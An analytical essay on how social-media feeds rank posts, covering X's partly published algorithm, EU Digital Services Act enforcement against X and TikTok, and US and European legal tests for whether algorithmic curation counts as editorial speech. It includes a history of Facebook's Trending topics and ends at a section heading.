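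X withheld the values of the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), although Twitter had disclosed such values in 2023. In the earlier example of posts A and B, the order flipped once a reply counted for more than 1.5 likes. Someone with X's formula but not its weights would know that replies help a post and blocks hurt it, but couldn't work out which of the two posts ranked first.

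X has also withheld the model that runs the live site and the data it used to train that model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, complained to Engadget after the January release that outsiders had the algorithm's code but no model to run it with. The May update partly addresses this complaint by including a small trained model, which has two layers and is about a 3-gigabyte download, so anyone can now enter an engagement history and get a ranking. But the small model may not rank posts the way the live one does, so we would learn very little about X from a test that found no political tilt in it.

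The missing model matters more than it would have in 2023. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that biases no longer have to appear in the source code, because they can be in the trained model. He adds that this model has learned to favour right-wing posts because anger keeps people on the platform. He may be right, but he can't have determined this from the published code, which is compatible with all three explanations in the Orange and Purple example.

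X designed its model so that a post's score depends on the post and the user but not on the other candidate posts, which would make a proper audit fairly easy. A researcher with access to the live model could take a post and a user's history, change only the author's identity and see whether the score changed. Repeating this for thousands of conservative and liberal accounts would measure any preference the model had learned for particular authors. X could run this test itself and publish only the results.

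*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) describes labels in the code Twitter released in 2023 that recorded whether a tweet's author was Musk, a prominent Democrat or a prominent Republican. The labels fed statistics to the system Twitter used to test new versions and did not change any scores, although Wiedemann cites this earlier code as revealing preferences for Musk's posts. The statistics could still have helped Musk. If managers reject every change that lowers views of his tweets, the feed will come to favour him even if no code boosts him. Twitter deleted the labels from the published code soon after people noticed them.

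Other readers wrongly reported that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. Messing traced the relevant code to Spaces, the company's live audio product. The boost for paying subscribers was clearly set by hand, and it could double a subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among those who did. Published code can therefore prove that a boost exists, but it can't rule one out as long as the company leaves parts out.

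In the same period, Twitter raised the price of large-scale access to its data to around $500,000 a year, so researchers could no longer check the code they had gained, which was only part of the whole, against what people saw.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, and pay for an independent audit every year.

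An Article 27 explanation can be accurate but of little help to an auditor. If an operator told its users "we show you posts you are likely to respond to, and we value conversation", that would correctly describe the Orange and Purple feed whether the tilt came from replies or from past behaviour. The law requires operators to give reasons but doesn't expressly require them to publish the weights.

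Article 40 is more promising, because it gives researchers access to data. One part covers data that is already public on the site, such as posts and like counts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X's failure to provide this data accounted for €40 million of the €120 million fine it received in December 2025. X had interpreted the rules on who qualified too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could have. The rest of the fine was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor public archive of advertisements, and no part of it concerned how X ranks posts.

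The penalty was the first under the DSA, which the European Commission enforces against the largest platforms. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the penalty. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach". *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it has plenty of evidence and will defend the decision.

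X has meanwhile agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting data automatically. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how an auditor would check it. The Commission still accepted it in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must consider. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

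This should make it easier to do studies like Graham and Andrejevic's well, covering more accounts over a longer period. But public data include how many people liked a post without the score the model gave it, so researchers can't use them to tell a boost from a surge of interest.

The other part of Article 40 covers a platform's internal data. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the detailed rules in July 2025. A researcher needs a national regulator's approval and must be studying risks to society in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. An obvious use would be to request the scoring logs from a politically tilted feed. Progress has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that officials were still meeting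 the platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests.

Companies can also raise a serious privacy objection to disclosure. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta might have breached their duties to researchers. Meta denied it. TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with the EU's privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A scoring log would contain people's viewing histories, which can reveal their politics or health. Researchers could often use average scores for groups of users instead, or examine the logs on the company's own computers, but someone would have to check that the company had supplied the right data.

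### The case against TikTok's For You feed

The Commission can go further than any researcher, because it can demand internal documents and impose fines. It used these powers to investigate TikTok's main feed, and on 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that the feed breached the DSA. European officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network.

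The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the feed recommends more videos of a particular kind as a person interacts with them more. The Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Its two preliminary findings are that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender leads people into such "rabbit holes", and that its safeguards do not work well enough.

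Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials examined TikTok's internal records and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They also tested the feed, using methods they keep secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. The investigation excluded illegal videos and videos that broke TikTok's rules. It concentrated on material such as the "what I eat in a day" trend, which can look harmless until someone has seen hundreds of examples.

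One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible, because test accounts can show whether the feed repeats itself after someone watches a dieting video, even if nobody knows how the model works. The Commission would have had a much harder job if the law had required it to prove why the videos appeared.

Some of the Commission's findings do concern how the algorithm works. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission believes the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length. Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while.

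A weighted sum can easily produce this result. TikTok's weights are not public, so suppose that watching a video to the end counts 10 and tapping "not interested" counts minus 20. A girl who is worried about her weight has a 60% chance of finishing a dieting video and a 10% chance of tapping the button. She has a 30% chance of finishing a video about dogs and would never tap the button on it. The dieting video scores 4 and the dog video scores 3.

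Dieting video = (10 × 0.6) − (20 × 0.1) = 4

Dog video = 10 × 0.3 = 3

The dieting video ranks higher, even though she has used the button on similar videos and might do so again. It would rank lower if the button's weight were below minus 30, or if viewing time didn't count at all. The software only has to predict her next response to produce this ranking. It doesn't have to plan ahead or benefit from making her more anxious, so the Commission's case doesn't depend on an incentive to steer her.

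The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change for an app on which most people watch far more than they tap. Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter suggests that the change might show people less material they dislike, but that relying on explicit preferences can also have side effects.

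### What TikTok measured and what it left out

In its 2025 risk report for the EU, TikTok identified a problem it calls "Concentrated Content" and accepted that repeated viewing can harm people's well-being even when each video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the report assessed this risk.

The report gives one set of ratings to a broad category called Online Engagement Risks, which also covers extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. Readers can't tell how much of that rating comes from the recommender. For adults, the report attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". This wording treats the feed as a reflection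 of users' behaviour, although the report's legal purpose includes assessing how the recommender's design contributes to the risk.

Isola finds little information in the report about what happens after someone watches a first video on a sensitive theme. An outsider would want to know how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme and whether the sequence keeps people watching for longer, all of which TikTok could calculate from its logs.

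TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to break up runs of similar videos. In the report, the company doesn't say how much repetition these models allow. To support its lower rating after safeguards, it cites the removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals isn't evidence that it works. For the tools that users control, TikTok reports how many people use them but not whether their feeds change.

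TikTok may have had much better evidence from the safety change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. It reportedly withheld the change from millions of users, a control group that Martin puts at about 10% of users. Comparing that group with everyone else would show how much the change reduced repetition, which is what a regulator needs to know. If TikTok has that comparison, leaving it out of the risk report is harder to excuse than not having measured the effect.

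TikTok says the Commission's findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The quoted statement doesn't identify an error, which is understandable for a company facing a legal case. Outsiders can't judge the dispute on the public evidence, because TikTok keeps its algorithm secret and the Commission keeps its testing methods secret, both partly to stop people from gaming them.

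TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission must consult the board of national regulators before deciding, and could then fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The findings were still preliminary at the start of December 2026. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that this was the fifth set of preliminary findings against TikTok, and that the company had so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

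The case has influenced a proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could add a prediction based on user surveys, give it a tiny weight and claim to comply. A regulator would need to see the weights to know whether the feed had changed.

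## How the law separates automated selection from editorial judgment

The word "solely" also matters in American constitutional law. The First Amendment limits government regulation of speech, and a company can be speaking when it selects and arranges other people's words, as a newspaper does. How far a state can regulate a feed therefore depends partly on whether the feed counts as its operator's speech. The US Supreme Court has said that a feed does count where the operator applies content standards, but has left open whether it counts where the feed responds solely to what users do.

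### Content standards as speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court (2024) considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, labelling or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained why Texas would probably lose on applying its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

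Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on older cases about forcing one party to carry another's message. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 1995 it let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay and lesbian group. But law schools could not use the First Amendment to turn away military recruiters, because a school isn't expressing anything when it hosts job interviews. Forcing a host to carry another person's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the host is expressing something of its own that the law would alter.

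Kagan treated the platforms like the newspaper and the parade because the platforms have content standards. Facebook and YouTube publish long lists of the speech they disfavour, and write software to remove or demote it. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. Texas pointed out that the platforms carry almost everything else. The parade did too, and Kagan thought that excluding a few messages was enough.

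In a footnote, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Taken literally, this excludes hardly any feed, since Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all have such standards. It could also leave open the legal status of the engagement-driven part of an ordinary feed. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision narrowly, as a signal that curation is expressive when it enforces a platform's guidelines. McBrien is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supports restrictions on personalised feeds.

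### Handing the decision to software

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about how much a person must decide for the First Amendment to apply. She thought it protects people at a platform who choose to remove posts supporting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, even if nobody reviews each deletion. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has chosen to exclude a point of view when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model decides which posts are hateful. She did not answer, but said that technology may "attenuate the connection" between a platform's actions and anyone's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

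Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, had similar doubts. He contrasted newspaper editors, who marked up articles with a blue pencil, with algorithms that rank posts by factors the platforms "may not even know". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* sets the two passages side by side and accepts that the justices raised important questions. The same writer has argued elsewhere that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. Another post on the same blog criticises Barrett for describing an algorithm that nobody in the case was putting forward.

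Instagram uses a language model to judge how informative posts are. This falls between Barrett's examples, because Meta chose the criterion but the model applies it. If Meta's staff gave the model a detailed definition and checked its answers, the model would be rather like an assistant applying an editor's rules. If they gave it only the word "informative", the model would make most of the judgment.

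Barrett also asked whether a company could claim this protection if executives abroad decided which viewpoints to promote, since foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. The dispute over whether ByteDance still runs TikTok's American recommender could therefore affect how far the Constitution protects the feed.

### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

A different law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, determines whether people can sue a platform over what it shows them. Under Section 230, an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Congress passed it in 1996, after a state court held that the operator of a message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

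Section 230 does not protect a platform from claims about its own speech. A company therefore has a reason to describe its feed as its own speech when fighting regulation, but to say the feed contains only other people's speech when fighting a lawsuit.

TikTok faced this problem in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions bind the lower federal courts in its region. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge" and she tried to copy it. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading and that its software was recommending it to children. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

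The appeals court revived most of the lawsuit. The judges reasoned that Section 230 covers only information from others, and that the Supreme Court had just called a platform's curated feed the platform's own expressive product. They concluded that TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect it. The court did not decide whether TikTok was liable for the death.

TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from those in *Moody*, which did not respond solely to users' behaviour, so the court didn't have to rule on a purely engagement-driven feed. The court also said that its answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video, because TikTok would then look more like a store of other people's material.

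The weakest step in the argument is from the First Amendment to Section 230. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses something by choosing it, but the words are still the reader's. Choosing what to print is also a large part of what publishers do, and Section 230 bars treating platforms as publishers of other people's material. If every such choice turned a post into the platform's own speech, the protection would cover much less than courts have supposed. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately, reached a similar result without taking that step. He thought Section 230 covers hosting other people's videos, but not knowingly distributing and recommending videos that the company knows could be harmful.

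The Third Circuit acknowledged that its decision might conflict with earlier rulings by other circuits. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that using algorithms to arrange and display other people's content did not make Facebook responsible for creating it. That year the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* that recommendations and notifications are not content in themselves.

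### Judges who disagree with their own precedent

The Ninth Circuit followed *Dyroff* as binding precedent in deciding *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* on 28 April 2026. Two Rohingya women, from a persecuted and largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, sued over Facebook's role in the violence against their community. They sought at least $150 billion on behalf of everyone affected. They argued that a ranking system introduced in 2009 was defectively designed because it promoted posts that got more responses, and hateful posts got more.

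The court illustrated the plaintiffs' theory with a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry, and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy post attracts furious comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more like it. The plaintiffs did not claim that Meta favoured such posts because it agreed with their content.

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher of information someone else provided. The court held that matching users with posts is publishing. It also held that Facebook had not helped to create what was unlawful about the posts, because its software treated anti-Rohingya material like any other content. The plaintiffs had used *Moody* to argue that the algorithm was Meta's own message, much as Nylah's mother had argued about TikTok's. The court rejected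 this argument because *Dyroff* had already held otherwise.

All three judges thought the precedent was wrong but agreed that they had to follow it. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would otherwise have let the case proceed. She thinks deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post is publishing, but recommending it is closer to the work of "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". In her view, a recommendation carries a message from the platform, whether a personalised algorithm, a simpler engagement formula or a human makes it. She thinks *Anderson* was right and urged a larger panel of the court to reconsider the precedent.

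Judge Ryan Nelson also thinks the court has stretched the word "publisher" too far, but he considered this the wrong case to correct that. He described the 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users, and thought personalised algorithms were more clearly outside traditional publishing. Berzon replied that the complaint did allege personalisation. Nelson would also like a case in which a platform promotes posts because of its own values rather than because users are likely to respond. As Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* explains, he would still protect some algorithms that Berzon would not.

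Nelson acknowledged that whether curation is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whether it is the platform's own content under Section 230, a distinction the Third Circuit did not address. He still thought *Moody* pointed towards denying Section 230 protection.

Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, criticises the panel for raising these doubts in a case that the lower court had dismissed without mentioning Section 230. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request. In separate cases about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial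 Begins*, so companies have less protection from litigation costs than they would like.

### California's argument that a feed is a mirror

In 2024 California passed SB 976, which forced a court to consider the question in the Supreme Court's footnote. The law restricts what it calls "addictive feeds", which choose or rank other users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. A company needs a parent's consent before it shows such a feed to somebody it knows is a minor. Minors can still search, and can see posts from creators they have expressly asked to see. The law does not restrict content standards.

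NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit declined to block the restrictions on feeds. The court wanted to know where each company's feed fell between expressing the platform's own message and reflecting users' preferences. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and submitted statements from engineers and experts about how their systems work.

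In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta*, decided on 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California refused to block the law. Each of the three companies had said that its feed conveys a message. TikTok said its message was that the videos are consistent with its values and that the user will find them informative or entertaining. Davila thought all three messages amounted to "we think you will find this content interesting", and that nobody at the companies had formed that opinion about any particular video. A model had predicted the user's interest from their history. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

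The companies replied that their staff make expressive choices, such as the decision to maximise engagement, while building and monitoring these systems. Davila accepted that staff make such choices but denied that the choices are expressive in themselves. He adopted an argument from the hearing that compares the companies' message to a sentence with a blank: we are showing you ____ because we think you will find it interesting. The companies write the sentence, but the software fills in the blank, and choosing what goes there is the editorial judgment.

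People decide what content standards prohibit. When a company bans nudity, somebody has decided that nudity is unsuitable, and the decision applies to every user. Davila said that such rules have a "moral valence" that personalisation lacks. We can't tell from a feed full of cat videos whether the company's executives like cats. He also rejected Meta's argument that having content standards makes the whole feed expressive. In his view, a court can protect the standards without protecting the personalisation.

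This is close to the difference between an editor's choice of stories and an engineer's choice of weights. EPIC made this point in a brief that Davila quoted, saying that the companies' choices "are designed to evaluate users, not messages".

The separation is less clear in practice. Davila described content standards mainly as an early filter, but Instagram's Explore also demotes potentially harmful posts after scoring them. Instagram also predicts how informative a post is, which brings a judgment about content into the ranking itself. A court that wanted to protect only the content judgments would have to separate them from the rest of a single score.

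Some feeds are also poor mirrors of their users. In Epstein and colleagues' study, X's feed promoted posts that ran slightly against its users' own values. Davila's legal conclusion can still hold, because an inaccurate reflection of users isn't necessarily a message. Counting a reply as five likes, for example, expresses no opinion about what the post says.

Some weights, however, do seem to involve opinions about speech. The Facebook employee who defended angry posts because they might be essential to protests was judging which speech deserves an audience, even though the debate was about a number in a formula. If the companies could show that such judgments shaped their feeds, they would have a better argument than one based on the decision to maximise engagement.

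Clay Calvert, a critic of the ruling, thinks Davila took advantage of a question the Supreme Court had left open. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they build an algorithm to show people what will interest them, and asks why the Constitution should protect a judgment that something is bad but not a judgment that it is interesting. The objection is a good one because editors routinely choose articles for their interest. A magazine editor who always used the cover that tested best with readers would presumably keep her First Amendment rights, even though the readers in effect chose it.

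The Supreme Court protected Facebook's removals without suggesting that a person had looked at all 25 million posts, which weakens the reply Davila could make that the editor has at least seen the cover. If people can express themselves through a general rule, the difference must be what the rule is about. A rule against hate speech is about a post's content, while a rule to show whatever gets clicks is about how people react to it. I think that difference is real, but it doesn't obviously justify giving one rule constitutional protection and the other none.

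Calvert adds that the standards and the personalisation are too closely blended to separate. The Supreme Court's statement that judgments about content "show up in" the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube gives him some support, but the Court did not say that those judgments make everything else in the feeds expressive.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two other organisations argue in a brief that the law violates teenagers' own rights by taking away tools that help them find other people's speech (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). This argument doesn't require the feed to be the company's speech. Davila had rejected a similar argument from the companies because teenagers can still search, but search is a poor substitute for recommendations when a person doesn't know that something exists. The law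 leaves the speech available but makes some of it harder to discover. A court could accept that this burdens teenagers' rights even if it agreed with everything Davila said about the companies.

The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the restrictions in the meantime (MLex's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube ask judge to block California's addictive feed law* (2026)). He refused (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). In September they urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). California filed its answer on 6 October, calling personalised feeds "habit-forming" and harmful to children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). On 4 November the same three companies sued over a second California law, AB 1709, which bars addictive feeds and other addictive features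 for minors. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments* says the new lawsuits mostly repeat the old arguments.

Davila's order is preliminary. He found the companies unlikely to win on the evidence so far, but said further facts could show that the restrictions are unconstitutional. Those facts would have to come largely from the companies, because outsiders can't see how much of a feed's ranking depends on content standards and how much on engagement.

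### Two European tests of editorial responsibility

European law approaches the question through responsibility rather than a right to free expression. Under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and online video, a provider has editorial responsibility if it exercises "effective control" over both the selection of programmes and their organisation. Organisation means the schedule for a broadcaster and the catalogue for an on-demand service.

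YouTube controls how videos are organised, but its users decide what to upload. The directive therefore has a separate category for video-sharing platforms, whose providers organise videos, including by algorithm, but do not have editorial responsibility for them. These providers must still take measures to protect children and limit certain harmful material. A broadcaster that runs its own YouTube channel can have editorial responsibility for that channel, even though YouTube's software determines who sees it.

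Netflix also uses software to personalise its homepage, but its staff license or commission the films. Netflix therefore has editorial responsibility for the catalogue, however automated the homepage is. On-demand services like this must follow rules about programme content and generally ensure that at least 30% of their catalogue is European. Two homepages can use similar ranking methods but fall under different rules because of who chose the videos available to rank.

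"Effective control" does not seem to require a person to make every choice. A television channel that let software fill its night-time schedule from a library of old films would probably still have editorial responsibility, since its staff had chosen the library and could change the schedule. The test depends on who has the power to choose, whether or not the choices convey a message.

The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase, "editorial responsibility", in a rule about labels. A person or organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. It does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

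Both conditions have to be met. Suppose a website publishes AI-written reports on council meetings. If an editor checks each report and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it, the reports don't need labels. If the publisher takes responsibility but nobody reads the reports, they do. They would also need labels if a volunteer checked them but nobody held editorial responsibility for the site. The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might try to count a quick glance as review.

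This rule covers how text is written, not how it is ranked. A feed that ranks human-written posts needs no label under the rule, even if no person has approved the ranking. If the operator added an AI-written summary of the day's political news at the top, the summary would need a label unless it met both conditions. The Digital Services Act separately requires the operator to explain how it ranks the posts.

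### Opposite answers for the same feed

The table applies these tests to a feed of user-uploaded videos. The feed ranks the videos by predicted engagement, and the operator removes or demotes some under its content standards.

| Test | What decides the answer | Result for this feed |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody* | Whether the operator applies its own judgments about content | Applying the standards is protected speech; ranking on behaviour alone remains an open question |
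| *Anderson* | Whether the recommendation is the operator's own expression | It is, so Section 230 does not protect it |
| *Doe*, following *Dyroff* | Whether the claim concerns publishing other people's posts | It does, so Section 230 protects the operator |
| Berzon's concurrence | Whether the operator recommended the post | It did, so Section 230 should not protect it |
| *Meta v. Bonta* | Whether personalisation conveys a message of the operator's own | It does not, but the content standards can |
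| Audiovisual Media Services Directive | Who effectively controls both selection and organisation | The operator lacks editorial responsibility |
| AI Act exemption | Whether people reviewed AI-written text and someone answers for it | It does not apply to the ranking |

Courts have disagreed about whether TikTok's For You feed is speech. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit held that the feed's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so the company lost its protection from a lawsuit. Judge Davila rejected TikTok's argument against regulation in *Meta v. Bonta* because he concluded that the feed's personalisation was not speech. The Third Circuit treated the feed as one expressive product, partly because of TikTok's concession, while Davila considered its parts separately.

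Davila's approach would make *Anderson* harder to justify. Nylah's mother complained about a recommendation based partly on her daughter's behaviour and age. If personalisation only reflects the user, the recommendation wasn't TikTok's message, and the Third Circuit's reason for denying TikTok Section 230 immunity fails. Nylah's mother would need a different argument, such as Matey's point about what TikTok knew.

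Berzon's approach has the reverse problem for regulators. If the full Ninth Circuit agreed that every recommendation is the platform's own speech, more people could sue over recommendations, but the companies would have a stronger First Amendment case against California. Protected speech can still lead to liability, as in defamation cases against newspapers, and a state can sometimes justify restricting it. But California would have to defend its law as a restriction on speech, which Davila's ruling lets it avoid.

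The US Supreme Court saw editorial judgments in YouTube's homepage because YouTube excludes and demotes videos it disapproves of. The European directive gives YouTube no editorial responsibility for its users' videos because YouTube doesn't control what they make and upload. These positions can both be true, since refusing some videos is different from choosing the whole collection.

None of these tests measures how much an owner influences what people see. An operator could run a chronological feed but move its owner's posts to the top for everybody, much as Twitter's engineers did for Elon Musk in its ranked feed. California's restriction on personalised feeds would not apply, because the boost uses no information about the user. A court following Nelson might well treat the boost as the platform's own message, and the First Amendment might then protect it from regulation. One person's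 control would be much more obvious in this feed than in TikTok's, which is much more personalised.

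## Telling automation from editorial control in working media

Someone who wants to know how a particular story reached the top of a screen can ask five practical questions, whichever law applies:

1. Does anyone judge the item itself? Setting the weight on replies doesn't count, even if it moves the story.
2. Do content standards override predicted engagement? If they do, an unsuitable story stays down however many people would click on it.
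3. Would an editor's disagreement change the result? This requires somebody with both an opinion about the story and the power to move it.
4. Can anyone state the reason for the placement?
5. Does a named person answer for it?

Editorial standards can be a fixed rule or one more number in the score, and only a fixed rule always overrides engagement. Suppose a site's editors rate a court ruling 9 out of 10 for importance and a celebrity's divorce 3, and the software adds one point for each percentage point of predicted clicks. If 2% of readers would click on the ruling and 10% on the divorce, the ruling scores 11 and the divorce 13, so the divorce ranks higher. A rule that every story rated 8 or more must be in the top three would keep the ruling there even if nobody clicked on it.

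When Facebook automated more of its list of trending topics in 2016, it told users in *Search FYI* that "there are still people involved in this process". People are involved in practically every feed, and knowing this doesn't answer any of the five questions. They might have written the software, removed duplicates or apologised afterwards without anyone judging that a story deserved its place. Nor does the use of software show that selection is automated, since a newspaper editor who checks click figures all day can still decide what goes on the front page.

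### Facebook Trending before and after its editors left

Facebook launched Trending in 2014 as a short list of popular topics, separate from the main feed. In May 2016 a former worker told the technology site Gizmodo that colleagues "routinely suppressed news stories of interest to conservative readers", as Reuters reported in *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). Senator John Thune demanded an explanation, and Facebook (2016) replied with an unusually detailed account of how it divided the work between people and software.

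Software looked for topics with a sudden rise in posts and put them in a queue. Contractors then either accepted each topic and wrote a short description, or set it aside for up to a day. They set aside about half of the topics at some point, mostly because the topics weren't tied to a real event. "#lunch", for example, becomes popular around noon every day but isn't news.

The contractors could also boost a topic, but only by a formula. A topic that led the coverage at five of ten listed news outlets became slightly more likely to appear, and one that led at all ten got a stronger boost. Facebook had used the strongest boost only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. The contractors therefore judged for themselves whether a topic was news, but relied on other newsrooms to judge its importance.

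Facebook examined more than 600 decisions by its Trending Topics reviewers and found no systematic political bias. It reported that they had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, although it could not exclude isolated cases of bias. The company was investigating itself, and equal rates would prove fairness only if the two sides' topics had deserved approval equally often.

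It also found that a rule in force until July 2015 might have kept out some stories. Contractors could not accept a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified page. Such a rule can hold back stories that begin on small partisan sites, even if everyone applying it is neutral.

Facebook responded to the accusations by giving its reviewers less to decide. It stopped using lists of news outlets to check topics. It also said it would no longer let reviewers set a topic aside because its source was "unreliable", since this gave them too much discretion. On 26 August it announced the more automated version of Trending and dismissed the editorial team.

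Within days, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the story had gone up automatically. But it also quoted a Facebook vice president, Justin Osofsky, who said the review team "accepted it thinking it was a real-world topic", which means a human was involved. The article misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence, and an editor who read that far would have seen the error.

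The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can't fix it* (2016) reports that Facebook's new reviewers had checked that posts about Kelly existed, but not that they were true. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* found that the old team had to verify topics independently, while the engineers who replaced it were instructed to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source.

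The Kelly story had appeared because enough people had written about it, and Facebook could state that reason exactly. Osofsky also apologised under his own name. The new system therefore did reasonably well on the fourth and fifth questions, but the reason had nothing to do with whether the story was true, and Osofsky had not chosen the story.

The Post followed Trending on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It recorded five stories that were plainly false and three that were profoundly inaccurate. One of them, about the iPhone's magical powers, came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. The Post had no matching count from before the dismissals, so its figures can't show how much worse Trending had become. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018) wrote in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that people were by then finding it less useful,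 and that it had supplied less than 1.5% of news publishers' clicks from Facebook on average.

### TikTok's heating button

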